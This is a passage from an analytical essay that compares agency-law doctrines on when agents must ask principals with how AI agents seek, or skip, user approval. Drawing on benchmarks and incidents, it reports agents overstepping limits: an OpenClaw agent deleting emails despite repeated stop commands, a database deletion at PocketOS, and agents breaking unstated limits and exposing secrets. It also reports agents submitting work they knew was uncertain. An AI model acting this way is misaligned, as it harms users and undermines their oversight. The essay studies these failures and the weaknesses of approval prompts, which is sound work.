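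Waite also reasoned that as long as Lamb & Co. used only the mail, Mee could assume that nothing urgent was happening and that someone would telegraph before putting a large debt on his property. Cunningham & Sons had seen a newspaper item about the ship on June 2, but Blatchford held that this did not oblige them to act, because the item did not suggest that anyone would pledge the cargo.

Lamb & Co. did properly consult Blake, the shipowner. On June 22 they warned him that if he did not send money, they would probably raise it by a loan on ship and cargo. He replied on July 4 that they should "make sure of yourself by bottomry". His reply bound his ship, and the bank kept its claim to the ship and freight. But Blake could not consent for the owners of the rosewood.

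Blake's consent was not well informed. He wrote that he had never had to do this before, hoped the cost would not be too much, and considered the ship "worth all expenses". He asked for the amount, but Lamb & Co. answered on July 20 that they could not yet estimate it precisely. The final bill was more than twice what the ship later sold for. The courts required the message to name the act, but apparently not the sum. Blake's approval had much the same weakness as initials beside "make a gift" on a power-of-attorney form, because he had considered borrowing in general but not a loan of $11,600.

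### When silence counts as approval

According to a June 13 letter from Lamb & Co., Knowlton had also taken Blake's earlier failure to answer his telegram to mean that Blake wanted him to "follow the customary routine". Blake later explained that he had not known whom to write to.

A principal's silence could sometimes bind him. In *Norris et al. v. Cook et al.* (1853), before the Circuit Court for Rhode Island, merchants had sent a ship and its cargo of lumber to agents in San Francisco and, by their own account, had ordered an immediate sale. The agents sold the ship but stored the lumber ashore. They later sold some of it at a lower price, and the rest burned in one of the city's great fires. In August 1850 they had written to the merchants that they were storing the lumber because nobody would offer more than $50 per thousand feet. The merchants received this letter and several others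 but did not reply until late October, and their reply did not mention the storage.

The jurors could not agree, and they sent Judge Curtis a note asking whether a principal's silence is evidence of approval. He replied that it is, if the agent has fully informed the principal and the principal does not object within a reasonable time. The jury found for the agents, and Curtis refused a new trial. He explained that the agents had to disclose plainly that they had departed from their instructions, and why. A principal who has not been told this has no duty to reply. The agents did not have to describe San Francisco's fire risks or storage charges, which merchants who traded there should know.

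By that standard, Blake's silence after the telegram did not approve a loan, because "dismasted, leaky" reported damage and did not propose one. There is also good reason to give silence more weight after an act than before it. If the merchants in *Norris* could have stayed silent without consequence, they could have waited to see what happened to the price of lumber, then kept any gain and blamed the agents for any loss. A principal who ignores a request for permission can't do this, at least if the agent waits for an answer.

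An unanswered question may still help the agent in another way. In *The Karnak* (1869), storm damage forced a ship carrying 720 bales of cotton from Galveston to Liverpool into Bermuda. The master wrote to the agent of the ship's and cargo's owners, got no reply in the time one could have taken, and then pledged the ship, freight and cargo. The Privy Council upheld the pledge of the cargo without needing to find that the owners had agreed. The master had tried to ask, and the emergency still required a decision.

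The House of Lords considered a more recent case of an owner's silence in *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981). Salvors had taken more than 15,000 tonnes of wheat off a stranded ship and stored it in Manila to keep it from spoiling. The wheat's owner received updates by telex but gave no instructions for weeks, and the Lords held that it had to repay the salvors' storage costs. Storage was a modest, protective step, so it would be risky to conclude from this case that a principal who ignores a message allows an agent to borrow or sell.

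### Faster messages, less authority

The duty to communicate is older than the Atlantic telegraph. Waite traced the English rule to *The Bonaparte*, an 1853 Privy Council decision, and ordinary mail was sometimes fast enough for the duty to apply. In *Goodwin v. United States* (1870), Drake considered a loan taken by the master of the schooner *Othello*, which had put into St. Thomas in December 1865 with a cargo of Army ordnance. A letter reporting its arrival reached the Army's quartermaster in New York within sixteen days. The ship stayed in port for six weeks, so there was probably time for a letter and a reply. The master never wrote about the loan, and the court held that he had no authority to pledge the cargo.

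The telegraph brought many more voyages under the rule. *The Circassian* (1869), decided by the District Court for the Eastern District of New York, concerned a steamship that had opened a new line between New York and Antwerp. A creditor of the owner, William Salem, had the ship seized in Antwerp shortly before it was due to sail with passengers and freight. To get it released, the master borrowed money on a bond that pledged the ship as security. Judge Benedict was inclined to think the need sufficient, since canceling the voyage would have ruined the line and probably led to claims larger than the debt. He also thought the lenders had a strong case in fairness. But he declared the whole bond void because the master had telegraphed New York to announce the ship's arrival and not to ask about the loan.

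Salem was insolvent by then and might have had no money to send. Benedict gave another reason for making the master ask: it makes "fraud and collusion more difficult" with little inconvenience to anyone. Otherwise, a master and a lender could invent an emergency and share the proceeds. So even when the principal's answer is easy to predict, asking lets someone outside the deal look at it.

American courts adopted the rule gradually. In *The Eureka* (1875), the District Court for Massachusetts left open whether a master had to contact the shipowner. According to the case's headnote, no court had yet required a separate message to the cargo's owners, although the court in *Goodwin* had required the master to try to contact the cargo's owner five years earlier. In *The Giulio* (1885), the Eastern District of New York held that a master in Spain needed the shipowner's approval before borrowing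 on the ship. The owner was in Italy and could be reached by telegraph or mail.

California wrote a similar condition into its general law of agency. Section 2320 of the California Civil Code, enacted in 1872 and still in force in 2023, allows an agent to disobey instructions when this is clearly in the principal's interest and "there is not time to communicate with the principal". Legislators did not have to amend it for the telephone or email, because its limit depends on the time available. When principals can answer faster, fewer emergencies leave no time to ask. Under such a rule, an AI agent whose user normally replies within a minute would rarely be allowed to disobey, though it would have more room to do so while the user was asleep.

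Modern statements of agency of necessity can be even stricter than the test in *The Hamburg*, which allowed a master to act if an answer would come inconveniently late. Thomson Reuters' *Law of Agency*, an Australian text, lists as a condition that contacting the owner must be impossible or extraordinarily difficult. The agent must also have been entrusted with someone else's property, face a commercial necessity, and act in good faith for the owner. Its example is *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874), in which nobody collected a horse that had arrived at a station. The stationmaster sent it to a stable, and the railway recovered the cost from the owner. Today a railway would presumably have to try phoning the owner first.

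Faster communications therefore seem to have narrowed the authority to act alone, mostly because courts kept applying much the same test. But Tim Vollans argues in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* that the main constraint on the doctrine today is the strict test for necessity rather than mobile phones and email. Waite's opinion supports him, since the pledge of the rosewood failed for lack of need. *The Circassian* is a counterexample, because there the need was probably real and the failure to ask decided the case. The two explanations also overlap, because on the Privy Council's reasoning there is no necessity if the owner can answer in time. The strictness of the test may therefore partly be a result of better communications.

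Vollans also points out a problem for third parties. A lender can rely on agency of necessity only if the agent could not get instructions, but the lender may not know what the agent tried. The judges in *The Hamburg* did not think it a hardship to make a lender ask the master whether he had contacted the owners. Waite similarly suggested that the Bank of St. Thomas might have been protected if it had asked and been deceived. But this protection depends on the agent's word, and the bank could have telegraphed Philadelphia itself once it knew whom to ask.

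### Instructions with two meanings

The shipping cases are about agents with no instructions for the emergency. Agents with unclear instructions get more protection. In *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872), a buyer in England sent agents in Mauritius an ambiguous order for sugar. The House of Lords protected the agents because they had followed one reasonable reading in good faith. Lord Leggatt (2023) restated the principle for the UK Supreme Court in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*: an agent does not break the contract by acting on an honest and reasonable interpretation of an instruction.

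Whether it is reasonable to act on an unclear instruction depends partly on how easy it is to ask. *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay a seller) for a sale of cloves. Lord Justice Robert Goff remarked that if an ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", it may well be right for the agent to have it clarified before acting, if time permits, "especially with the facilities of modern communications available to him". This cautious remark covers only obvious ambiguity, so it does not require an agent to look for doubts in an instruction that seems clear. The babysitter who finds amusement-park tickets on the counter could probably still act without calling, unless something about the tickets was obviously odd.

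An agent may also need to ask when an instruction contains an obvious mistake. In *Hilton v. Westminster Bank* (1926), which Leggatt discusses, a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a check. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong check number, and the bank paid the check. The Court of Appeal thought the bank should have asked what he meant. The House of Lords accepted that a bank could have such a duty, but found that this bank had not breached it.

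A bank must ordinarily carry out a clear instruction promptly. In 2018, Fiona Philipp told Barclays to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, because criminals had persuaded her and her husband that their savings needed protection. Barclays telephoned her before each of the two payments to check that she wanted to go ahead, and she said yes both times. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to refuse on the ground that she might have been deceived.

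## Stockbrokers and clients who approve every trade

An American stockbroker must either get the client's approval of each trade or hold written authority to trade without asking, which the industry calls discretionary authority. Brokers have been able to telephone their clients for generations, yet the industry still requires express grants, which suggests that they are needed even when asking is easy.

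This rule comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a broker may use discretion only if the client has given "prior written authorization to a stated individual or individuals". That rule replaced FINRA's *2510. Discretionary Accounts*, which contained the same words. Because the client must name the person, an authorized broker can't simply pass the account to a colleague.

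A discretionary account requires the client's signature and the firm's written acceptance, and a supervisor must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing. The firm must also review the account often for trades that are too large or too frequent for that account. So when a client no longer approves each trade, the firm has to take over some of the checking.

A narrow exception lets a broker choose the time and price of an order without written authority. It applies when a client says "buy 200 shares of Ford today", which settles what to buy and how much. "Buy some Ford" leaves the amount open, so the broker needs written authority. For ordinary clients, permission to choose the time and price lapses at the end of the business day unless the client signs and dates a specific statement to the contrary. FINRA gives no reason for the time limit in the rule, but a plausible one is that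 after three weeks of price changes, a broker who is still choosing when to buy is in effect choosing whether to buy.

Another exception lets silence count as consent. After a merger of money market funds, for example, a firm may move clients into a new fund unless they object. The firm must first send each client a table comparing the fees, a comparison of the funds' objectives and a prospectus, then wait at least 30 days. Judge Curtis set a similar condition in the San Francisco lumber case, where silence counted only if the principal had been fully informed.

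Rule 3260 leaves little room for implied authority. Suppose a client has talked all month about wanting more shares in chip makers, and the broker buys some without calling. The broker is in much the same position as the babysitter who finds amusement-park tickets on the counter. Under the Restatement's general test the broker might well have had authority, but under Rule 3260 the purchase is a violation. This fits the prediction that express-grant rules stay strict when asking is easy, but the strictness may have other causes. Brokers have traditionally earned a commission on each trade, which is a good reason not to let them infer permission, and written authority avoids later arguments about what someone said on a call.

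### Ten thousand small trades

The rule lets clients veto trades, but a client can approve every one. Courts have dealt with this problem in cases about churning, which is excessive trading by a broker to earn commissions. In *Mihara v. Dean Witter & Co., Inc.* (1980), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a client had to prove that the trading was excessive for the client's investment objectives, that the broker controlled the trading, and that the broker intended to defraud the client or recklessly disregarded the client's interests.

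A broker with written discretion clearly controls the account. Control is harder to judge when the client kept the right to refuse trades, as in an early Ninth Circuit case, *Hecht v. Harris, Upham & Co* (1970). Bertha Hecht was a widow who had inherited her husband's securities. Her broker, Asa Wilder, telephoned almost every business morning and visited at least once a week. She received a slip for every transaction and laid the slips out on a table, "separating the buys from the sells", to discuss them with him.

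Between 1957 and 1964, her account fell from about $533,000 to $251,000. Her broker made more than 10,000 trades in it, or about six every business day. She paid about $189,000 in commissions and markups, roughly $19 a trade, so no single confirmation slip would have looked alarming. The trial judge found that she could tell she was paying commissions but did not know enough to judge whether the number of trades was excessive.

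The Ninth Circuit held that Hecht could not complain that the trades were unsuitable for her, because she had known about them and gone along with them for nearly seven years. But accepting each trade did not mean she had accepted all 10,000, so she could still complain that there were too many. She recovered about $232,000 in commissions and interest.

The same gap can arise for anyone who approves acts one at a time. A user might reasonably allow each of 200 small purchases by an AI agent and still be shocked by the bill. Reading each approval prompt (a request to allow or refuse one act) more carefully would not help much if the prompts never show a running total.

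### An engineer and a minister

In January 1971 Samuel Mihara, a supervising engineer at the aircraft maker McDonnell-Douglas, put $30,000 into an account at the brokerage firm Dean Witter. His broker, George Gracis, recommended investments, and Mihara approved them. There were 33 transactions in March alone. The account's turnover rate for 1971, which is total purchases divided by the average amount invested, was 9.3. Courts had suggested that an annual rate of six is excessive. Half the securities that year were held for 15 days or less.

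By May 1973 Mihara had trading losses of $46,464, and Gracis had earned $12,672 in commissions, mostly in the early months. A jury found for Mihara and awarded $24,600 in compensation, plus punitive damages of $66,666 against the firm and $2,000 against Gracis. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict. It held that a broker can control an account without written discretionary authority, and that the broker has enough control when the client "routinely follows the recommendations of the broker".

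Merrill Follansbee, a Presbyterian minister with an economics degree, also approved frequent trades that his broker recommended, but he lost his churning suit. His first year with the broker, Chester Bjerke, went well, and Follansbee introduced him to friends as "the boy wonder of Wall Street". In 1969 he followed Bjerke to another firm and agreed to trade even more aggressively. After heavy losses he sued, and the trial judge found for him, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment in *Follansbee v. Davis, Skaggs & Co., Inc.* (1982).

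The court asked whether the client had enough "intelligence and understanding" to evaluate the broker's recommendations and to reject one that seemed unsuitable. Follansbee clearly did. He read company accounts, valued his holdings every week, suggested investments for Bjerke to look into, and sometimes rejected Bjerke's ideas. He put $10,000 into a cattle-feeding venture against Bjerke's advice, after giving a false answer about his tax bracket, and lost all of it. The court also thought the trading was not excessive for someone who wanted quick profits.

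The two decisions are hard to reconcile. Mihara might have lost under the test in *Follansbee*, because he had two engineering degrees and ten years' experience of investing, and one of his former brokers testified that he had a "good knowledge" of the stock market. The judges in *Follansbee* explained that the phrase about routinely following recommendations was only shorthand for the reasoning in Hecht's case, but Mihara was not much like Hecht. Procedure may partly explain the difference, since a jury had already decided for Mihara and the appeals court only had to decide whether the evidence supported its verdict. Mihara had also complained about his losses from April 1971 onward, first to Gracis and then to the office manager.

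Mihara's complaints did little good at the time. Dean Witter's computer produced a report whenever an account had at least 15 trades or $1,000 in commissions in a month. It missed his account in March but flagged it in April and May. The manager told Mihara he was "on top" of the account, and nothing improved. An automatic check like this doesn't depend on the client's attention, but someone still has to act on it.

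### What a client's yes is worth

Both decisions allow a court to ask whether a client who formally approved a trade was in a position to judge it. This makes the churning cases a useful guide to rubber-stamp approvals, which someone gives without examining the act. But the test in *Follansbee* is mainly about ability. A client stays in control while he has the capacity to use "the final right to say 'yes' or 'no'", and the court did not require him to use it well or often.

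Suppose a programmer and her father each tap "allow" on the same command from an AI agent without reading it. The programmer could have understood the command, but her father could not. By analogy with *Follansbee*, she would be responsible for the result, while he could argue that the agent was really in control. This distinction seems a fair way to assign blame, but it is a poor way to predict whether a bad command will get through, because both of them would approve it.

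Even an expert can lack the relevant facts. In *Carras v. Burns* (1975), which the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Follansbee*, another appeals court asked whether the customer could evaluate the broker's suggestions "based on the information available to him". If an AI agent's approval prompt leaves out the amount or the recipient, the user's skill is little help in evaluating the request.

A serious objection to questioning a client's approvals at all is that a competent adult may decide to trust an adviser, and that decision deserves respect. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that hardly anyone keeps a broker they don't trust, and that clients who have one they trust will usually take the advice. If courts set aside their approvals whenever the trades lost money, clients could keep the gains and sue over the losses. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping. If 98 of 100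 proposals are good, an attentive client will approve 98. The important measure is the catch rate, the share of unwanted acts that the reviewer refuses, which is hard to work out from a list of approvals. The court in *Follansbee* looked for other signs of judgment, such as refusals and independent research, and a designer could look for similar signs in an AI agent's logs.

I think this objection is right about responsibility for individual trades, but less convincing about an adviser who earns more when the client trades more.

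FINRA came to a similar view about excessive trading. Its rule used to apply only if the broker controlled the account. *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) proposed dropping that condition because control was hard to assess, and customers who tried to prove it in effect had to admit they lacked sophistication. FINRA also worried that the condition gave unscrupulous brokers an unwarranted defense. It removed the condition effective June 30, 2020, in line with the SEC's new Regulation Best Interest.

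Since then, a client's competent approval of every trade has not protected a broker from a FINRA case over excessive trading. FINRA must still prove that the broker recommended the trades and that they were excessive for that client, so a broker with a client as keen on quick profits as Follansbee might still win. The change does not affect fraud cases, so a client who sues for churning as fraud must still prove control. In June 2026, FINRA expelled a New York firm with nine brokers for churning (Kelly, 2026, *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning*).

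### Agents that earn no commission

The comparison with AI agents is weakest on motive. Gracis and Wilder earned money from the trades they proposed, whereas an AI agent normally earns nothing when its user taps "allow". A long run of approvals is therefore less suspicious, and error is a bigger worry than exploitation. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde that tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent its entire holdings, which it reported were worth about a quarter of a million dollars. Even a fairly inattentive owner might have noticed that figure on an approval prompt.

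Conflicts of interest can still arise in less visible ways. In a letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress warned that a model's training data may favor certain companies or investment products. FINRA's Greg Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists poorly designed reward functions among the risks of AI agents. Users can't easily see a bias that came from training, whereas a broker's client can see a commission on a confirmation slip.

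AI trading agents also fall outside much of the supervision that Rule 3260 requires. In May 2026 the brokerage firm Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect outside AI agents to a separate trading account. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask, and "all investment decisions are yours". A customer who tells the agent not to ask gives up the veto, much as a client does by giving a broker discretion. But Robinhood does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents, whereas a firm with a discretionary account must approve each order and review the account. Customers get a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

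Rule 3260 restricts firms and their registered brokers, so it probably doesn't apply to software that a customer brings. Dropping the control condition may not help these customers either, since FINRA still has to show that a broker recommended the trades, and Robinhood says it recommends nothing. The law is unsettled. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether using an outside agent changes a broker's duties, and whether the SEC had required or recommended procedures for approving trades. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) says it is unclear even whether such an agent gives investment advice and, if it does, who counts as the adviser.

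Speed is another difference. A broker could usually wait for a client to answer the telephone, but Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks human review is unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. This is a good argument against requiring approval for each trade when a strategy depends on seconds, but an agent that rebalances someone's retirement savings four times a year can wait a few hours for an answer.

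## An email agent that was told to ask and did not

Rule 3260 determines in advance whether a trade needs the client's approval, so a stockbroker does not have to judge. AI agents often have to decide for themselves when to ask, or remember their users' instructions about it, so an agent may fail to ask even when it can reach its user in seconds.

### A lost instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. It ran on her Mac mini, and she could message it from her phone. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, and she had come to trust it.

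Yue then gave the agent her real inbox. In posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied to his weblog, she said she had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and had added, "don't action until I tell you to".

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches the limit, the software around the model replaces older text with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. Yue wrote that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction as a result. Her weeks of testing probably could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

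A screenshot shows the agent planning to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, the last time in capitals, but it carried on. She had to run to the Mac mini to stop it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The agent later apologized and promised, "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The next compaction could have removed that promise too, unless the software stored it permanently.

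The explanation about compaction comes from Yue herself. It explains why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it didn't obey her later messages, which she sent after the original instruction was lost. Perhaps the software delivered new messages only after the agent finished its current batch of commands.

Yue's instruction was clear, so the legal duty to seek clarification is barely relevant. She had withheld authority to delete anything until she said so. The agent only needed to follow that instruction, but it no longer had it.

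### Missing the gap, or guessing anyway

Other agents fail to ask because they don't notice that anything is unclear, or because they notice and guess.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice when a request lacks detail. A model shortened 500 reports of problems in real software projects, removing much of the detail. The tested models received either the full or the shortened report and could question a simulated user who had the full one. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the shortened reports when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, and on 18% when told that asking was critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder, a Chinese model about as good at programming, never asked under any wording of the prompt.

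Stronger encouragement made some models ask more often but didn't make them better at judging when to ask. Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from failing to ask about 81% of the shortened reports to failing to ask about 10%, but it also began asking about 36% of the complete ones. Llama 3.1 70B asked about more than 90% of both kinds under the strongest wording.

These models are old, but newer ones have had similar trouble with less obvious gaps. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps or contradictions into each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent would find most of them only after starting work. A simulated colleague supplied the missing information if the agent asked about it directly. With complete information, four leading models of early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for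 themselves what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%.

OpenAI's GPT models rarely noticed a gap and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed gaps more often, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. This kind of guessing is harder to excuse as a reasonable misreading, because the agent had already recognized that the instruction was unclear. It may also be easier to prevent, because software could monitor the agent's reasoning for such remarks and pause the task.

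Telling a model to ask doesn't always work, even in a short exchange. *SWE-Journey* (2026), a test of coding assistants over long conversations, found that most models asked for input in fewer than 20% of turns, and that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes started writing code even when prompted to ask. Claude Opus 5 asked often, which helped it work out what users wanted.

The agent also has to ask the right question. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), nine recent models carried out 74 web tasks for simulated users who described the tasks in their own words. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting barely changed its average completion score on these requests (0.434 to 0.421).

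### When nobody states the limits

Express-grant rules are about what an agent may do, so the most relevant experiments leave a limit out of the instructions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, using four harnesses (the software that manages a model's memory and tools), including OpenClaw. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the limits, such as which files the agent could read, were vague or missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions, but the researchers estimated what full answers would have achieved from how the same model and harness did with complete instructions.

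| Missing from the instructions | Agent asked | Agent kept within the limits | Success | Estimated success if every question got a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 31.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 15.6% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The limits | 4.9% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent has a reason to ask about a missing goal because it can't get far without one, but it can finish a task without knowing the limits. When limits were missing from the instructions, agents finished 77.5% of tasks, about the same share as with complete instructions, and broke a limit in every task they finished.

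This is a little unfair to the agents, which may have been unable to know some of the limits. But in the one model and harness that the researchers examined closely, 95% of runs without stated limits exposed secrets or internal data. A careful human assistant would probably have hesitated in some of those cases.

The estimates in the last column assume asking carries no penalty and answers are complete. Even so, the success rate when limits are missing rises only from zero to 3.2%, because the agents asked so rarely. Reducing the penalty for asking would not make them ask more often. A different harness might, since the same models running in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of all runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% in OpenClaw.

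### Doubt and danger

An agent that asks only when it is uncertain may take a dangerous action without asking because it is confident. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 2,208 instructions for maintaining software systems, such as deleting old files or undoing a release. They varied how clear the action was, how clear the target was, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could act without confirmation.

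The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0% when it would have spread to other people's work and been impossible to undo. They asked more often as the target became less clear, but the stakes made little difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent something definite to ask, such as which of three files the user means, while danger alone does not. When the target was very unclear, only 8.6% of the actions agents took were safe, compared with 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly. The study used fairly small or older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer agents may do better.

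Express-grant rules are based on the danger of a power rather than on doubt about what the principal wants. Mechem, for example, called the power to borrow perilous. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act requires specific words authorizing a gift even when the agent is quite certain that an elderly principal would want to make it. A duty to ask when in doubt would not stop that agent from making the gift.

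### Who decides that a question is needed

A rule to ask when in doubt depends on the agent recognizing its own doubt. A rule that names specific acts, such as "no deletions without approval", avoids this problem because someone has already decided when the agent must ask. Software outside the model can then enforce the rule by blocking those acts until the user approves them.

Enforcing the rule in software matters as much as listing the acts it covers. Yue's instruction mentioned archiving and deleting, but the rule existed only in text that the model could lose. If she had given the agent permission to read her mail but not to change it, the agent could still have made its suggestions, and any attempt to trash an email would have failed regardless of what the agent remembered. The restriction would also have stopped an agent that saw no ambiguity or one that decided to guess.

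Huang and colleagues' results suggest that stating a rule in plain words helps a lot, since agents kept within stated limits in 98.7% of runs. But those runs lasted five minutes at most, which leaves little time for an agent to lose track of an instruction. And if an agent broke a limit in 1.3% of its daily tasks, a user who gave it one task a day would see nearly five violations a year, which may be tolerable if they are mistaken searches but not if one of them deletes an archive.

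A defender of judged doubt can reply that models are learning to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding questions about information it actually lacked and penalizing irrelevant ones. It got better at asking and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. But automatic checkers can penalize agents for stopping to ask. Li and colleagues compared tasks in their original wording with the same tasks requested by a simulated user. Among the tasks that required an action and went worse with the simulated user, 40% involved an agent that correctly stopped because the user wanted a draft or a review first. The checker marked those stops as failures. Developers who train agents to satisfy such a checker will teach them not to stop. Better judgment would also have done little to help Yue, whose agent had lost the instruction it needed to follow.

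### Acts missing from the list

The main objection to naming acts is that nobody can name them all. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an AI system will often push something its user cares about but forgot to mention "to an extreme value". Suppose Yue's mail software had blocked deletion and nothing else. An agent trying to clear the inbox could still have marked 3,000 messages as spam, which many mail services delete automatically after a month.

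A list can also include the right action without preventing the agent from taking it on the wrong target. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a test system when it deleted the live customer database and its backups. A user who had approved deletions for the test system might have thought that settled which deletions the agent could make.

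Broader categories help with both problems. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software agents, proposes that people should explicitly approve any action that is irreversible or externally visible, which would cover both the spam trick and ordinary deletion. But someone has to decide which commands are irreversible, and if the model decides, the rule depends on its judgment again. The paper also proposes that an agent should refer unfamiliar cases to a person. For example, an agent that has handled thousands of refunds under $100 should ask about its first four-figure refund. Ordinary software can check the size of a refund, so this trigger doesn't depend on the model being uncertain.

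Another solution is to list what the agent may do and require approval for everything else. Rule 3260 works roughly like this, with a narrow exception for time and price. Read-only access to an inbox is a very short list that permits only reading. If the agent then tries something nobody thought of, it has to ask or is refused, and the user finds out about the gap in the list before any damage occurs.

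I think requiring express authorization is the better default where mistakes are hard to undo, but it means the agent will ask the user many more questions. A user who allows an agent only to read files will have to approve every edit, test and download. Most of those requests will be harmless, but the user will still have to notice any that are harmful.

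## Claude Code's permission prompts and what users catch

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally showed its user an approval prompt and waited for a yes or no before doing almost anything except reading and searching files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, by default "every file write and bash command asks for approval". Bash runs typed commands, which can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk.

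This design resembles an express-grant rule applied act by act. A general instruction such as "fix the login page" did not authorize the agent to edit a file or run a test, because each step needed its own permission. Asking took almost no time, since the user was often at the keyboard and could answer with one keystroke. Each permission was also as specific as possible, covering one exact command rather than a class of acts. If asking principals at the moment of action makes them think, these prompts should have had that effect.

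Users can still choose this behavior, now called Manual mode, but Anthropic has since changed the usual default to a mode in which software reviews most actions.

### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and that clicking through so many leads to approval fatigue over time. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) took as a sign that many users were approving by reflex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI search company Perplexity has identified the same weakness.

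Many users probably do click through, but a high approval rate is as weak a sign of it here as it is for a stockbroker's client. The share of requests that a user refuses depends on three quantities:

refusal rate = *u* × *c* + (1 − *u*) × *f*

Here *u* is the share of requests that are unwanted, *c* is the share of unwanted requests that the user refuses (the catch rate), and *f* is the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. Suppose 5 requests in 1,000 are unwanted and the user never refuses a harmless one. A perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of requests. A reviewer who catches only one of the five approves 99.9%. Their approval rates are almost the same, even though the second reviewer lets four unwanted requests through.

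The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous for the same reason. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. Some users also approve quickly because they plan to watch the agent and stop it if necessary. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can work during a long series of edits, but it is less useful against a command that deletes a database in one second. It can also fail, as when Summer Yue's agent kept deleting email after she told it to stop.

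Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts were tiring them. Anthropic reported that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some Bash commands in advance, and many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows every Python command also allows programs that delete files or send them to a stranger, though the rule may look limited.

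Such rules are standing grants of authority, and the broad ones are close to the general powers that Munnings gave his agent. So when a strict rule produces too many questions, principals may replace it with a much looser one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports about agents and files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some of those users knew the risk but accepted it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

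### One dangerous command per tester

To measure a catch rate directly, researchers have to show people a request that the researchers already know is bad. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. With a sample this large, chance could move that figure by only about two percentage points in either direction. (Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.)

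The catch rate also fell as prompts accumulated. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized the timing of the swap. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they may account for part of the difference.

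Fatigue during the session cannot be the main reason for the low catch rate, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Shorter sessions would therefore not have helped much. Testers may have brought the habit of approving from their own work, failed to understand the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter.

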